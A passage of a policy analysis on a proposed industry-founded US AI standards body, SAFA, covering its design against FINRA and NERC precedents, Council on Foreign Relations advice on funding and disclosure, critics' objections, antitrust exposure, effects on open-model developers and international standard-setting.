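The September plan therefore keeps FINRA's industry origins but drops most of what makes FINRA effective. As far as anyone has explained, a company could ignore SAFA's verdict on its model, and SAFA could do little about it. SAFA would start out more like Responsible Care, whose early members signed a yearly form and faced no penalty for doing little.

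Restoring the missing features would require a law. Fortune (2026) overlooked NERC when it described the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies. NERC enforces its electricity standards under a different federal commission. It may be the better precedent for AI, since its job is to prevent physical failures and it too began with voluntary rules.

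### The Council on Foreign Relations' advice

In July, while government supervision still seemed likely, the Council on Foreign Relations published detailed advice on the design in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Two of them had worked on AI in government, one as the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and the other as NIST's chief AI adviser. All three accept FINRA as a reasonable starting point but think the details will decide whether anyone trusts the result.

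Nguyen and colleagues' first concern is funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and this practice damaged public trust when the ratings proved wrong. FINRA addresses the problem with a board on which public members outnumber industry members. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough because of what critics call "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's attention moves away from the public's priorities.

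They would instead separate three jobs. Funders outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through the engineering consortium MLCommons. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations, for example the research organisation RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights.

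As reported, SAFA would be founded by three AI companies and would both write the standards and accredit the people who check them, which is nearly the opposite of the advised separation. That separation would give better protection, but the advice includes no source of neutral funding. UL's standards writers now have a large endowment of their own, but UL took more than a century to reach that point.

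The rest of the advice, which also bears on drift, is that companies should promise several years of funding and access to their models, including unreleased ones, in a single agreement so that none can quietly withdraw either. This would protect SAFA against the kind of sudden loss that emptied the state governments' cyber center.

A body that tests every leading model will sooner or later discover something that governments want to keep secret and foreign spies want to obtain. Nguyen and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the company and classified details of dangerous abilities. A small group with security clearance could tell the testers about real threats, but the government would not write the tests. The paper argues for these limits because "national-security designations expand when left undefined". Without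 them, a body that began with public safety could end up working mainly for the intelligence agencies.

They also want proper careers for evaluators, with rules on conflicts of interest, so that the job does not become a route to working at an AI company. Because models change quickly, they would certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than a single test result. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protect funding for assessments of privacy and other rights. None of the four functions reported in September clearly covers such rights. The consortium at NIST left a similar gap when it dropped fairness from its work.

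### Who objects, and why

The objections come from opposite directions. Zuckerberg and Huang questioned new AI regulation in general. Two days after Amodei's September call for a slowdown, Huang called such warnings "irresponsible" and said predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science". In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) opposes a regulator under White House control but supports independent standards and audits.

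Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create one in response to public worry. The doubt is fair, since the Forum already lists support for standards among its core tasks, and three of its founders now apparently want something firmer.

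Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the sharpest attack on September 13, when he accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but questioned who would write them, who would have a say and whom they would protect. His objection would apply even if all of SAFA's standards were technically sound.

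### The limits set by antitrust law

Antitrust law usually lets rivals agree on how to test a product, but it exists partly to stop them from agreeing to hold products back. The companies came close to such an agreement in September, when Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for slower development. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

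Several executives can publicly support the same policy without having made a deal, so the subscribers will presumably need more than speeches to prove one. Their suit concerns the slowdown, not the standards body, but it is still awkward for SAFA because Hassabis's July proposal included the power to coordinate a slowdown. The functions reported in September did not include that power. Leaving it out lowers the legal risk but also removes what might be the most useful power in an emergency.

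A private AI body that gave up government supervision would also lose a defence against antitrust claims. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions, because the SEC had the authority to oversee them.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the experts who answered the question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption would mean that antitrust law did not apply to the companies' cooperation, while guidance would only tell them what regulators are unlikely to challenge.

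Guidance is safer for anyone SAFA might shut out, because they could still sue. Hydrolevel, a small maker of boiler parts, needed that right when a competitor misused an engineering society's code. The drawback for the companies is that guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' suit.

### How it could shut out open models

SAFA could unintentionally exclude open-model developers. Hassabis wanted developers to work with the body on serious weaknesses found after a model's release. Google can correct a model within hours if it runs on Google's own servers, but a developer that has published its model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. A rule requiring every developer to be able to repair released models would therefore exclude open models.

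Such a rule might be justified, because criminals can strip the safeguards from an open model, but it would also remove some of the founders' cheapest competitors. One way to tell the two motives apart would be to check whether the standard limits the harm a model can do or requires a method that only closed models can use. An open model that knows too little biology to help anyone make a weapon would meet a limit on harm.

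Costs could have the same effect. A $2 million audit would hardly matter to Google, but it could stop a university from releasing a model.

The planners have made some allowance for open-source developers. Hassabis wanted open-source representatives on the board, and leaving most open developers out of the first round spares them the cost of complying. But the founders may then write the first standards without them and apply those standards to them later. A board seat would be worth more if its holder could vote on the threshold that determines whose models SAFA evaluates.

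### How it could serve a national race

The three AI leaders compared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), including Hassabis and Amodei, all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. There is a practical case for this, since the leading companies and the federal testing center are American. But the body's standards could then become a way to keep Chinese models out of other countries' markets, even if those models aren't dangerous. The White House would probably welcome that because it wants the United States to dominate international standards.

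OpenAI has tried to address the worry by calling for international as well as national standards. Altman did so before the UN Security Council on September 23, a day after 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. But OpenAI has also asked the US government to lead global work on standards for self-improving AI. Britain's AI Security Institute has offered its expertise to an industry-wide effort, so American companies would not have to write the standards alone.

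Reserving seats for allied governments, as Nguyen and colleagues propose, would be a firmer safeguard than speeches. They also argue that a trusted certificate would help American models compete abroad against cheaper ones built to "someone else's standards". A certificate can do that honestly if Chinese developers can earn it on the same terms, by passing the same tests. The planners have not said whether this would be allowed.
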